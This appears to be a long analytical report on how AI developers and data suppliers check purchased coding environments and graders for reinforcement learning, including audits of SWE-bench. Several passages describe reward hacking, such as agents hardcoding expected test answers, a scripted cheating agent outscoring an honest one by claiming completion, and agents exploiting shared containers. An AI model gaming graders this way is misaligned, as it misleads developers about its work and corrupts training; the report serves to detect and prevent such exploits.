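Suppliers rarely get a grader right on the first try. One founder said that checking against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". This is probably because fixing one exploit does not reveal the next, so someone has to run a capable model again and check how it got its reward. The checks also have to continue as models improve, since a stronger model may find an exploit that a weaker one missed.

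Even a grader that no model can exploit may reward mediocre work. A neolab researcher pointed out that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. In the bill-splitting library, one fix might be four clear lines and another a hundred lines that are hard to maintain. Both would earn a reward of one, and neither would be a false positive, because both do what the instruction asked. But the reward would not train the model to prefer the better code.

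Buyers are asking for environments that resemble a programmer's whole working day. One founder had seen demand move from SWE-bench-style tasks towards environments with GitHub, the issue tracker Linear and a code editor. Kourabi and Patel describe a task in which the agent, halfway through building a feature, receives a message in a copy of Slack asking it to change the feature. Such a task is closer to real work, but the supplier has to make sure that several programs work together and that the grader checks the result against the right version of the request.

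### Quality control as the limit on growth

Barber and Denain asked what held suppliers back, and one founder called maintaining quality at scale "the number one bottleneck". The founder said it was hard to manage experts and check their work, but not especially hard to find them. Another founder said their company could earn more if it could produce more tasks at the required quality.

A founder who says this is also advertising, since it implies that the company turns down money rather than deliver bad work. But a researcher at a neolab, on the buying side, described the same difficulty in finding people who could oversee contractors, motivate them and make sure they were not simply using language models to write the tasks. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either statement alone, though neither shows that suppliers slow down when quality suffers. Some may deliver on time and leave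 the repairs to the customer.

Part of the difficulty is that writing a good task takes more than programming. One founder valued knowledge of the field and skill at prompting models above knowledge of machine learning. A researcher thought that heavy users of coding agents might be better than AI researchers at judging what models can and cannot yet do. An engineer can build a reliable container and still fill it with tasks that are too easy, unclear or unlike anything programmers do. A researcher complained to Barber and Denain that everyone "vibe codes" website copies, building them with a language model and little inspection, and that the results are often buggy and useless.

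Suppliers can try to solve the problem by employing people permanently. Yunzhong He, who researches post-training and evaluation at Scale AI, discusses this in TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, an October 2026 interview from the podcast Silicon Valley 101. He thinks people whom a supplier trains and employs full-time do better work, but the supplier cannot expand as quickly. A large crowd of contractors is more flexible, but each person's quality is harder to guarantee, so the supplier has to check the people as well as their output. He considers this checking one of Scale's strengths, and it is a selling point for his employer. The trade-off applies to Scale's competitors too.

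The Scale researcher also found little agreement among buyers about graders. Some want programs that check the state of a database, some want rubrics, and some want people to choose the better of two results. He contrasts these preferences with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks graded only by programs. Such differences make quality control harder to standardise, because a supplier cannot test whether a language model applies a rubric consistently in the same way that it tests whether a program accepts wrong code.

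### What contractors say about their work

The people who write tasks and criteria often work for a supplier under short contracts. According to Kourabi and Patel, a contract with an expert typically lasts at least a quarter, and the expert may design tasks, write expected solutions and specify when the model should get a reward. Contractors are therefore well placed to see how faults arise, but few have publicly described their work on coding environments. Most of the available accounts are about other kinds of data.

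The Turkish news site bianet interviewed a freelance communications expert, whom it called Victoria, who worked through a talent broker on a project for a leading AI developer. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers received no pay for assignments that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at the same time. Victoria had been billing twenty hours a week, but she found only three hours of work over her last two weeks because others took new tasks within seconds.

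Victoria's account suggests how time limits could damage quality. She said that the grading criteria kept changing and that team leaders, some of whom had put "No DMs!" on their profiles, rarely answered questions about faulty tasks. Under these conditions, a contractor who finds a contradiction in a task can lose pay by investigating it and may get no answer by reporting it, so the quickest course is to guess what the client wants and move on. Victoria did not say that she or her colleagues did this, and she was not writing software tests.

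Another worker, Deniz, had spent two years on a project for the Russian technology company Yandex, which bianet describes as paying less than its American competitors but offering more stability and better leadership. Even so, he and the rest of his team of 30 learned by email, without warning, that the project was over. Other workers have also complained about pay, and in April 2026 Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time.

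Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a later article by Z Finance, describes a more extreme case from China, an order for 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming. The developer paid 50 yuan for each, or 5 million yuan in total. The main contractor kept 20 yuan and passed the work on for 30. A second firm handed it to campus agents and part-time recruiters for 12 to 15 yuan, and the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan, or 3 to 6 per cent of what the developer had paid. A student who spends an hour on one difficult question therefore earns at most 3 yuan for that hour.

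Z Finance reports that buyers usually inspected only 3 to 5 per cent of a delivery, so contractors polished the first 5 per cent and used scripts to fill in the rest. This would work only if buyers inspected the beginning of the delivery or could not recognise the scripted items, because a random sample of 3,000 items would contain about 2,850 of them. The story is believable as an account of careless buying, but it concerns questions and answers rather than environments with graders, and it is not evidence that 95 per cent of any coding supplier's tasks are bad.

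### Broken environments and the 5 per cent rule

Auriel W makes a more specific complaint about environments in *I Don’t Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro*, a guest post for the newsletter Latent Space. She has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models and has read thousands of records of attempts over five years. She objects that suppliers sell training environments that crash at random, fail under light use or give different results depending on which of two processes finishes first. Researchers may have to throw an environment away after it has ruined a training run, she writes.

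One of her examples is a sales agent that works in a copy of a customer database. A caching fault makes the database return information that is several minutes old. The agent makes a sensible decision based on this information but loses the reward, and after enough attempts it learns to avoid the correct procedure. The same thing could happen in a coding environment if the tests ran against an old compiled copy of the program. They would still fail after the agent fixed the bug in the source file.

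A different error occurs when the environment does not reset completely between attempts. The model can then gain or lose a reward for something it did not do. Suppose one attempt at the bill-splitting task fixes `split_amount` and the corrected file is still there when the next attempt begins. The next agent passes all the tests without changing anything. A fresh container for each attempt should prevent this in a simple coding task. The risk is greater when attempts share a database, an issue tracker or another service outside the container.

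Silicon Star's reporting for Huxiu partly supports her description. An environment has to restore sent emails and altered records to their original state before the next attempt, and keep data from many simultaneous attempts separate. In 2025, some teams' models often failed evaluations because the underlying system broke down, and heavy use could crash an environment completely. By late 2026 this happened much less often. The improvement was in environments these teams used for evaluation, so it may not extend to everything on the market.

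Auriel W also criticises graders that check only whether the tests pass. In her coding example, the agent reads the tests and writes the expected answers into the program without understanding the bug. In the bill-splitting library, an agent doing this would return 334, 333 and 333 for a total of 1,000 cents and leave the bug in place for every other total. Nearly all coding tasks depend on tests, so buyers can hardly reject every grader that uses them. Her criticism is best read as a demand for tests that the agent cannot see and that cover more than one obvious case, or for a second check of the code itself.

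Several other faults on her list would be easy to miss because nothing visibly fails. If a service takes too long, the environment may return a default value where a real service would report an error, so the model never learns to try again. If rounding gives excellent and adequate work the same reward, the model cannot learn the difference. An environment may also include a convenient button that the real product lacks, and the model comes to rely on it.

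Her rule of thumb is that if more than 5 per cent of attempts fail because of the environment, the developer should repair the environment before blaming the model. To apply this rule, someone has to read the failed attempts and decide whether the model or the environment caused each failure. She recommends that a broken environment stop immediately with an error, so that the developer can exclude the attempt before it affects the model's weights.

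She gives no calculation for the threshold, but a simple one shows why 5 per cent is a lot. If a developer makes 32 attempts at each task and each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking, about 81 per cent of tasks will have at least one broken attempt. At 1 per cent, the share is still about 28 per cent. A single broken attempt does most harm on a task that the model otherwise always solves. Thirty-two successes would leave the model unchanged because the rewards are identical, but with 31 successes and one failure, training discourages whatever the model did in the broken attempt.

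The rule measures breakdowns per attempt, not the share of tasks with faulty graders. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions would not count as a breakdown, because it runs without error even though it rejects correct code. An environment could therefore meet the 5 per cent standard with many unfair tests. Auriel W does not estimate how many purchased environments fail it.

### Returns, blacklists and alleged abuses

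Developers can also judge a purchase by its effect on a model. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy and to run ablations. In an ablation, a developer trains one copy of a model on its usual data and another on the same data plus the supplier's tasks, then tests both. If the second copy is no better, the tasks were not worth their price. Developers blacklisted suppliers whose data they found to be a mess, and according to Huxiu's later article the exclusion is permanent.

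An ablation tests the value of a delivery more directly than inspecting a few tasks by eye, but it does not show why a delivery failed to help. The supplier's tests may reject correct code, the tasks may be too easy, or the model may already have learned the same skills elsewhere. Good and bad tasks in one delivery can also cancel each other out. The developer has to pay for two training runs, and a small difference between them could be chance.

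Many buyers appear to use quicker methods. Z Finance reports that developers often look through the data or try it on a very small model, and that two companies may disagree about whether a batch is good after training on it. A Chinese developer therefore has less reason to trust an environment because Anthropic or OpenAI has bought it. Even if the first buyer's engineers checked every task, their model may have had different weaknesses.

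Some purchases may have little to do with quality. A person in charge of data purchasing told Z Finance that large companies had approved big budgets for computing and data at the start of the year, then had trouble obtaining advanced chips. Since the data money was already approved, the companies reasoned that buying more data could hardly make the results worse, although Auriel W's account of ruined training runs suggests that it can.

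Several people in the Chinese trade say personal connections matter too. Developers' requirements can change from month to month, and a supplier with a friend at the developer's company may hear about a change two weeks before its competitors. Silicon Star also reported a more serious allegation, that some suppliers privately promised shares or part of their profits to people who could influence purchases. A buyer who stands to profit from a supplier's next funding round has little incentive to report that the supplier's tests are wrong.

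Other alleged abuses include buying benchmark questions to raise a model's score and having experts put their names to synthetic data, which a language model generated. Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher quoted by Z Finance, believes that apart from a few leading companies, most small data startups sell synthetic data that someone has at best glanced over. Synthetic tasks need not be bad if someone tests them, as the SWE-smith project does with its artificial bugs, but it is deceptive to charge for expert judgement that no expert exercised.

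Z Finance describes some data companies publishing benchmarks designed to make models fail, then selling training data to developers alarmed by their low scores. The grader may be so narrow that a model gets zero for a reasonable solution that takes a different approach, or the instructions may be deliberately ambiguous. Rejecting correct work in a benchmark helps these companies sell data, but training tasks made the same way would bring the buyer no improvement.

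These claims come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom compete with the companies they criticise. The two Huxiu articles are less independent than they look, because the later one relies on Silicon Star for the 5-million-yuan order and the allegation about shares. Most of the alleged fraud concerns written answers, expert reasoning or records of office work. A supplier could likewise pad a delivery of coding tasks by having a model write them and an expert sign them off. But a buyer can run a coding task's tests against the original code and the reference solution before training begins, which is much cheaper than asking a lawyer to reread 100,000 answers.

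## Published procedures: how a coding task is checked before training

Developers, suppliers and researchers have described many checks beyond running a task's tests on the original code and the reference solution. The fullest account from a buyer is Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026. Reflection develops open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It gathered several million tasks from open collections, suppliers and its own task-generating software, and kept nearly one million for its main training run. It found the suppliers' tasks good and difficult but expensive, while the open tasks needed a lot of filtering.

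A published procedure is good evidence of which faults a company has encountered, because few companies would pay for a check against a fault they had never seen. It is weaker evidence of how carefully staff apply the check, and it rarely includes the number of tasks that failed. Reflection's totals do not give a defect rate either, because the company also dropped tasks that were too easy, too hard or too similar to others.

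### Rebuilding the environment and running the tests

A buyer begins by building the task's container on its own machines. Reflection required this for every terminal task (one where the agent works through a command line), including those it had bought. A rebuild catches missing libraries, incompatible versions and downloads that no longer exist.

A task that builds successfully for its supplier may still fail on other machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the group runs that benchmark, reports that 16 of the 500 tasks do not run reliably on its machines. Typical causes are tests that need network access and repositories that conflict with the listed versions of their libraries. OpenAI used 477 of the tasks to test GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then repaired the rest and used all 500 for later models. Reflection checked the tasks it built from repositories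 by putting a known solution through the same steps as a model's work in training. It extracted the code change, applied it in a separate container and ran the tests there under the same resource limits.

Next, the buyer checks that the tests fail on the untouched repository and pass once the reference solution is applied. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) expresses this condition as ε(R, S, T) = 1 and ε(R_fix, S, T) = 0, where ε is 1 if the tests fail and 0 if they pass. R is the repository before the fix, R_fix is the repository after it, S is the environment and T is the test configuration.

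Their experiment gives a good reason for running the tests both with and without the fix. The team, from Baidu and the Harbin Institute of Technology, had language-model agents build containers for 1,000 tasks from 200 repositories in ten programming languages. One agent worked out what a repository needed, others wrote the installation and test scripts, and another ran the tests and traced each failure to a missing library or a wrong command. Averaged over two models, the tests passed with the fix in 49.0 per cent of tasks, but they both passed with it and failed without it in only 38.4 per cent. So in more than a fifth of the environments that worked with the reference solution, the tests also passed on the broken code. A model trained in one of those environments would get the full reward for changing nothing. SWE-Factory, an older system also tested, built fewer working environments,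 but almost the same share of them had this fault.

Reflection checked terminal tasks with a script that did nothing, which had to score zero, and a script containing the reference solution, which had to score one. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) describes running the same two checks after every change to a task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Snorkel AI is a data supplier, and the article's author, Justin Bauer, also reviews tasks for the benchmark.

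A task can pass both stages for the wrong reason. In the bill-splitting example, the original code fails with an import error because it lacks `spread_remainder`, and the reference solution passes. The check does not detect this problem or the missing 1,100-cent test, because it runs only these two existing versions and not the new code the model will write.

### Repeating the runs

Running the same code several times exposes tests that fail at random. Reflection ran the do-nothing script and the reference solution five times each on terminal tasks, and required each to get the same score every time. Turing repeats its validation three times before delivering a SWE-bench-style task. In the final pass, it also confirms that the repository is still public, that the developers have not reopened the pull request and that no required file is empty.

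Running a correct solution three or five times catches only serious instability. Suppose the solution fails one run in 20, the breakdown rate at which Auriel W would stop and repair an environment. It would still pass five runs in a row about 77 per cent of the time (0.95 to the fifth power) and three runs about 86 per cent of the time. A buyer would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Each run takes only as long as the tests and needs no language model, so a buyer could do more of these runs than full attempts at the task.

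The conditions of the runs matter as much as their number. Five runs on an otherwise idle machine would probably not reveal the problem with the speed test in the bill-splitting example. Bauer ran Terminal-Bench tasks in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that a single clean run had not. Some tasks also allowed too little time, memory or processing power, and version 4.0 of the benchmark raised these limits.

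Some tasks give different results on each run, even on a stable machine. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guideline by a Terminal-Bench reviewer, describes a task in which the agent trains a small model of word meanings. A standard test is whether "queen" minus "woman" plus "man" leads to "king". The reviewer ran the task 25 times, and "king" ranked anywhere from first to fortieth among the suggested words. The result of a test that required "king" to be in the top ten would have depended partly on chance, and the reviewer never found a version that seemed satisfactory.

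### Comparing the instruction with the tests

None of these runs can show whether the instruction and the tests describe the same job, so someone has to read both. Turing first screens tasks against 15 rejection criteria, such as duplicate tasks, unstable test names and oversized code changes. It then gives each remaining task a score from 0 to 3 for how clear the issue is, and another for whether the tests cover it without being too strict or too lenient.

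Turing's software first generates two complete sets of ratings for each task, which the company labels "Expert 1" and "Expert 2". An engineer with at least five years' experience reviews both and makes the decision, and another with at least eight years' experience checks the result. This is faster than having four people rate each task, but the first engineer sees the software's ratings before forming an opinion and may be slow to disagree if both sets omit the same fault. Turing publishes neither the minimum score nor the share of tasks it rejects.

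Reflection used language models, which it calls judges, to make this comparison for the tasks it built from repositories. It gave the first judges the instruction, the tests and the reference solution. They checked for instructions that gave away the answer or relied on a missing attachment, and for test commands that could report success regardless of the outcome. Reflection rewrote the instructions it could repair and checked them again.

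A second review withheld the reference solution from the judge model, because a model that has seen the solution may rate a vague instruction as clear. The judge model checked whether a solver could determine every tested requirement, whether the tests enforced the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. It assessed each question three times independently, and a single negative verdict was enough to reject the task.

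Reflection then had separate agents check for the two opposite errors, and both agents could run code. The ambiguity judge looked for correct solutions that the tests would reject. In the bill-splitting task, it could distribute the leftover cents inside `split_amount`, run the tests and see the import fail. The failed run is much stronger evidence than an opinion that the tests look strict.

The verifier-strength judge looked for wrong solutions that the tests would accept. Before opening the tests, it listed what the instruction and the repository required. For the bill-splitting task, the list would say that the shares add up to the total, that they differ by at most one cent and that splitting among zero people still produces an error. The judge would then match each requirement to a test and try to write incomplete code that passed, and the one-cent fix would pass. Reflection counted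 only shortcuts that a solver could find without seeing the tests. This seems right for training, because a gap that no model could discover would do little harm.

The separation makes sense because a task can have both faults, as this one does. An overall quality score could let the two cancel out, and repairing one fault could hide the other. Both judges will still miss a requirement that the instruction, the repository and the tests all omit, such as how to handle negative bills if nobody considered them.

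The reference solution can also reveal missing information. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* describes reading each solution to see whether it investigates the problem or goes straight to the answer. For example, someone who planted spelling errors in a set of invoices can write a solution that corrects exactly those errors, while an agent using an equally sensible method might miss a few. If no step in the solution would have revealed the problem, the task may depend on something only its author knew. The guideline also recommends testing outcomes rather than methods. One Linux task tested whether the right users could perform the right operations, but it also tested for particular permission settings, though others might have worked equally well.

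### Checking the judges

Language models make it practical to compare the instruction and tests of hundreds of thousands of tasks, but they pass some faulty tasks and reject some sound ones. A developer can measure these mistakes only by having people assess some of the same tasks. Reflection did this with expert annotators for the more than 15 automated quality checks on its terminal tasks. When the annotators and the model judges disagreed about what a check was for, Reflection revised the check's definition. It also expanded the checks to cover faults it discovered later. In some of its generated tasks, for instance, the agent was supposed to learn how a sealed program behaved by using it, but could take the program file apart instead.

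Asking a judge several times is a poor substitute for this comparison. If a judge misses a fault 30 per cent of the time and its three verdicts are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time. But three verdicts from the same model are unlikely to be independent, and if the model cannot recognise the fault, it will miss it every time. Strict rules also discard good tasks. If each of the nine verdicts in Reflection's second review had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound task, about 37 per cent of sound tasks would fail the review.

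Repeating the runs, however many times, would also not reveal a faulty judge setting. *How flawed RL environments can produce misleading AI agent scores*, by Mukherji, Mantravadi and colleagues, describes one such fault at Centific, a supplier whose examples come mostly from office work. Centific was sending its judge only the first 600 characters of each answer, and no warning appeared when the judge graded the fragments. The scores changed when Centific raised the limit to 2,000 characters.

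Calibration matters even more if the software that writes a task can revise it until the judge approves. *POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop at the Chinese developer Tencent, which produced 97,659 training environments from scientific code. One model wrote each task and another checked it and suggested corrections, for up to three rounds. Of the tasks that failed the first round, 49.4 per cent passed a later one. Many of these had probably been fixed, but repeated submission also gives a bad task more chances to be approved by mistake. If a judge wrongly approves an unrepaired task one time in ten, the task has a 27 per cent chance of being approved within three rounds. Reflection allowed its terminal-task generator ten rounds, which would raise that chance to 65 per cent at the same error rate.

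Tencent's team then had three researchers with doctoral-level training independently review a random sample of 600 finished tasks. A task was accepted only if all three approved it, and 27 tasks (4.5 per cent) were rejected. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 4,400 tasks that passed the automatic judge would fail this review. These were scientific analysis tasks that a developer made for itself, and the rejection rate for purchased software tasks could be higher or lower.

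Model judges that assign the reward during training need at least as much care as those that inspect tasks beforehand. According to *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Terminal-Bench allows a language model as grader only in rare cases, where the task's author can show that it essentially never makes a mistake, for example by showing that several different models always reach the same verdict. At Turing, a human calibrator periodically re-scored samples of the codebase-exploration tasks, some of whose criteria rely on a model, and compared the results with the automatic scores.

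### Blind solves and impossible tasks

The most direct proof that a task can be solved is a person solving it without having seen the tests or the reference solution. This blind solver gets only what the model gets, and the usual grader scores the result. In the bill-splitting task, a blind solver would probably fix `split_amount` directly and fail because of the import, which would expose the fault that the reference solution hid. One of the founders who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a blind solve before trusting a task that the model never solved.

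One successful blind solve shows that a task is possible, but a failure does not show that it is impossible, because the solver may have lacked the skill or the time. A blind solve is also a poor way to find weak tests, since a competent person normally submits correct code. If the solve takes an engineer a day, the wages alone will exceed the $200 that some tasks cost.

Turing's account of its SWE-bench-style tasks does not mention blind solves. For the codebase-exploration tasks, experts investigated each repository with the tools available to the agent, and their solutions had to score above 99.9 per cent. But those solutions became the reference, so a high score shows that the grader accepts its own reference answer, not that a second expert would have reached the same one.

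Reflection used a strong model instead of a person to check terminal tasks. It discarded tasks that the model failed to solve within a fixed number of attempts, while acknowledging that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible. This filter removes many broken tasks with little effort, but it also removes some hard ones that the model might have learned from later.

Bauer's experience at Terminal-Bench suggests that the other checks do not replace investigating whether people or models can solve a task. After the benchmark's tasks had passed every check, including an automated review against 35 criteria, runs of the reference solution, trials with agents and human review, he studied whether the hardest ones were solvable. Snorkel AI reports that most were, but a small number were not. In some of these, the instruction and the grader conflicted. In others, the time limit was too short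 for the work that the reference solution assumed.

### Measuring the pass rate

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted each task to have a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer might discard a task once its pass rate reached about 70 per cent. One person suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of zero, 5 and 30 per cent, so that some would become useful later.

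The two versions of the minimum accept noticeably different shares of hard tasks. A task with a true pass rate of 2 per cent has a chance of 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73 per cent, of at least one success in 64 attempts, so a buyer who requires one success will reject about 27 of every 100 such tasks. With 128 attempts, the chance rises to about 92 per cent and the buyer rejects about eight. Doubling the attempts also lets in more tasks below the limit. A task with a true rate of 0.5 per cent has a 47 per cent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts.

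A small number of attempts gives little information about difficult tasks. Turing reports making ten attempts per task to calibrate its codebase-exploration suite. In ten attempts, a task with a 2 per cent pass rate would be solved at least once only about 18 per cent of the time. The company delivered more than 1,000 tasks but reports only "more than 5,000" attempts, about half of what ten attempts at every task would require. Turing may have tested only some of the tasks this way, or the total may be much higher than the rounded figure.

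A developer that retires tasks at the upper limit of 70 per cent is probably trying to save computing power for skills the model has yet to learn. A task that the model solves 70 per cent of the time still produces useful groups of attempts, because the chance that all 32 attempts succeed is about 1 in 90,000. At 2 per cent, by contrast, all 32 attempts fail about half the time, and the model learns nothing from them.

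A pass rate cannot distinguish hard tasks from unfair ones, and when it is low, the only successful attempt may have passed by cheating. Selecting for difficult tasks can also raise the proportion of faulty ones, because overly strict tests make easy tasks look hard.

### Trying to cheat the grader

A developer can look for exploits before training by asking an agent to cheat. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* proposes running a version of each task with an instruction to hack it, then examining how the successful attempts earned their scores. A second experiment gives the agent the names and formats of the tests. If agents then succeed much more often than expected, the tests may be easy to pass without doing the work. The guideline's author has automated the first experiment for every task proposed to Terminal-Bench.

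Reflection built an adversarial agent to test terminal tasks, including ones it had purchased. It gave the agent a list of known kinds of reward hacking, told it to seek the full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution, and removed every task on which the agent succeeded. Terminal-Bench often repairs such tasks instead. Snorkel AI describes rewriting graders to check the system's final state rather than how the agent reached it. Removal is simpler for a buyer with millions of candidate tasks, but a supplier that spent a week on a task has more reason to repair it.

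Reflection also took precautions that did not depend on predicting a particular trick. It removed later versions of the code from repositories and ran the grader in a separate container, so that changes an agent made in its own container would not carry over to the grader. In its generated terminal tasks, the agent and grader had originally shared a container, but Reflection separated them because the shared container was too easy to exploit. For tasks made by deleting a feature from a working program, it had adversarial agents search the container for remaining copies of the deleted code.

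Mukherji and colleagues describe the clearest example from a supplier, Centific, which runs four scripted agents on each task before any real model attempts it. An honest agent solves the task properly, a second agent cheats, a third does nothing and a fourth acts at random. On one task, the honest agent used its tools 75 times, while the cheating agent used none and wrote a paragraph claiming that it had finished. The cheating agent received full marks on four grading criteria, and the honest agent scored zero on three of them. The cheating agent outscored the honest one on 13 of 16 tasks. Mukherji and colleagues attribute this to grading criteria that reward convincing written claims. The result does not carry over directly to ordinary coding tasks, where unit tests run the code itself, but it could apply to coding tasks that a model grades with a rubric.

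Even if an adversarial agent finds no exploits, a later model may find one, because it may be more inventive and gets thousands of attempts during training. A search for deliberate exploits may miss honest mistakes, such as the one-cent fix, unless the adversary also tries plausible wrong solutions, as Reflection's verifier-strength judge did.

### Reading attempts and training on a small batch

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* recommends running five attempts at a time and reading the failures to see what they have in common. In one case, GPT-5 kept opening nano, a text editor designed for a person at a keyboard, and got stuck in it. The score alone would have suggested that the task was hard. Centific found a fault in software that another team used to run its agents. Mukherji and colleagues report that 97 of 100 attempts by one model ended at the same point because the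 software mistook a step of silent reasoning for a lack of progress and stopped the run.

Reflection compared groups of attempts during training. If two nearly identical code changes received different scores, the grader was probably unstable. If every attempt in a group failed, a judge model investigated whether the task was hard, vague, broken or wrongly graded. Another judge examined passing solutions, and those it classified as hacks got no reward. This protects training from some faults that earlier checks missed, but a mistaken judge can deny reward to correct work.

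Some suppliers apparently do not read models' attempts at their tasks. The editors of Latent Space listed this first among Auriel W's complaints about suppliers when they introduced her article *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*. Reviewers who read only the failed attempts will miss weak tests, because weak tests let incorrect solutions pass.

A small training run tests all the earlier work under realistic conditions. Reflection put an initial batch of the terminal tasks it had generated through every stage, including training. The trial exposed containers that were too small, graders that ran out of time, ambiguous instructions, easy tasks and exploitable graders. Reflection then changed its generating software and its checks, and it kept removing tasks during later runs as new hacks appeared. Such a trial is better at finding faults that affect many tasks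 than at finding one bad test among thousands, which may not visibly change the model's average score.

### Inspecting a sample of a delivery

A buyer that cannot examine every task closely can inspect a random sample and estimate the defect rate from it. If the buyer finds no faults in a sample of 50, it can rule out only defect rates above about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If 6 per cent of the tasks were faulty, a random sample of 50 would still contain no faulty tasks about 4.5 per cent of the time. A delivery of 1,000 tasks could therefore include nearly 60 faulty ones.

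Larger samples improve the estimate slowly, and the upper limit on the fault rate falls to 1 per cent only after about 300 tasks without a fault. The buyer also has to choose the tasks at random, or the supplier can polish the ones it expects the buyer to open. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, the upper limit after 50 clean inspections is nearly 12 per cent, so 50 careful inspections that include running alternative solutions may be more informative than several hundred quick readings.

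### Which checks reach purchased tasks

| Check | Tasks from suppliers | Developers' own tasks and open tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the environment | Reflection, terminal tasks | Epoch AI; Guo and colleagues |
| Fail without the fix, pass with it | Reflection, terminal tasks; Turing | Reflection, repository tasks; Guo and colleagues |
| Repeat the runs | Reflection, five times; Turing, three times | Snorkel AI, also in parallel |
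| Compare instruction and tests | Reflection, model judges; Turing, people with machine-written drafts | Reflection, separate ambiguity and verifier-strength judges |
| Blind solve | A founder's remark to Barber and Denain | None of these documents |
| Measure the pass rate | Reflection; Turing | Reflection |
| Try to cheat | Reflection, terminal tasks; Mukherji and colleagues, office tasks | *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*; Snorkel AI |
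| Read attempts | Reflection, people and model judges | *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*; Snorkel AI |
| Train on a small batch | Chinese buyers' reported ablations | Reflection, generated terminal tasks |

The entries for Reflection are the most valuable in the middle column because they come from a buyer. Reflection reports that all terminal tasks, including purchased ones, went through several stages of filtering, and that it worked with suppliers to improve their tasks. The evidence is thinner for repository tasks. Reflection mixed suppliers' tasks with its own and filtered the pool for quality and difficulty, but it describes the ambiguity and verifier-strength judges as part of its process for building its own tasks. Other buyers may check tasks more thoroughly or much less so.

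The suppliers' accounts come from companies advertising how careful they are. Snorkel AI says it builds its commercial datasets the same way as Terminal-Bench, but the detailed account describes the public benchmark. For better evidence, Mukherji and colleagues suggest that buyers request the scores of the cheating and do-nothing agents for every task, a rerun of the reference solution after the latest change, and the name of a reviewer who does the job in question for a living. Centific would benefit if buyers adopted this list, since it already performs these checks, but buyers can verify most of the answers themselves.

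Nearly all of these checks test whether the reward is correct. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, methods for checking correctness are well established, but researchers have paid much less attention to measuring the diversity, complexity and realism of environments. Centific built a task, with fully checkable results, in which a sales agent looked for new customers in the company's customer database. A reviewer who worked in sales pointed out that nobody does this, because salespeople find new customers with a different tool. The reviewer also objected to the most heavily weighted grading criterion, which rewarded unrealistic caution and which an agent could satisfy by doing nothing. A coding task could likewise pass every test run and every judge and still teach a model to do something that programmers rarely need.

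Faults also surface after delivery. Terminal-Bench numbers its versions so that users can see what has changed. The middle number goes up when a grader changes, perhaps because it was too strict or open to hacking, and users then have to regrade earlier attempts. The last number goes up for smaller repairs that leave old scores valid, such as fixing an unstable reference solution. A supplier that sells one dataset to several developers would need a similar system to pass on a repair requested by one developer to the others.

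## Audits: how often coding tasks and tests are faulty

Some faulty tasks pass checks like these, and outsiders can count them only in public collections. An auditor re-examines approved tasks and reports how many are faulty. The result depends heavily on which tasks the auditor picks and what counts as faulty.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI asked engineers to assess 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three working independently on each, and kept 500 that looked fair. Epoch AI was confident that only 5 to 10 per cent of the 500 were flawed.

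In February 2026 OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. Of the 138 problems, 82 (59.4 per cent) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 49 of these the tests required specific implementation details, in 26 they checked behaviour that the description left out, and the other seven had various faults.

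The 59.4 per cent applies only to those 138 problems. A test that rejects correct code makes a model fail repeatedly, so a sample of repeatedly failed problems was bound to contain many such tests. The audit found faults in 82 of the full 500 problems, about 16 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because the audit left out the other 362. Few of those are likely to have impossible tests, since o3 solved them consistently. But they may well have weak tests, which make a problem easier and which an audit of failed problems will mostly miss.

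A model's success does not prove that a problem is fair either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A buyer that keeps every task a strong model can solve, as Reflection did with terminal tasks, could therefore keep some that can be solved only from memory.

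### SWE-bench Pro, a supplier's work in public

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro, which offers a rare public view of how a supplier makes coding tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Scale published 731 of them, held back 858, and made the other 276 from private code bought from startups.

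Scale used most of the checks that suppliers now advertise. Professional engineers built the containers. Scale ran the tests on each reference solution several times and dropped the task if the solution did not pass consistently. Reviewers then read the fail-to-pass tests and removed any that were irrelevant to the task or too broad. Deng and colleagues also knew that tests often reject valid solutions for using unexpected names, so Scale's writers added to each instruction a list of requirements based on the tests, and gave class and function names where the tests needed them.

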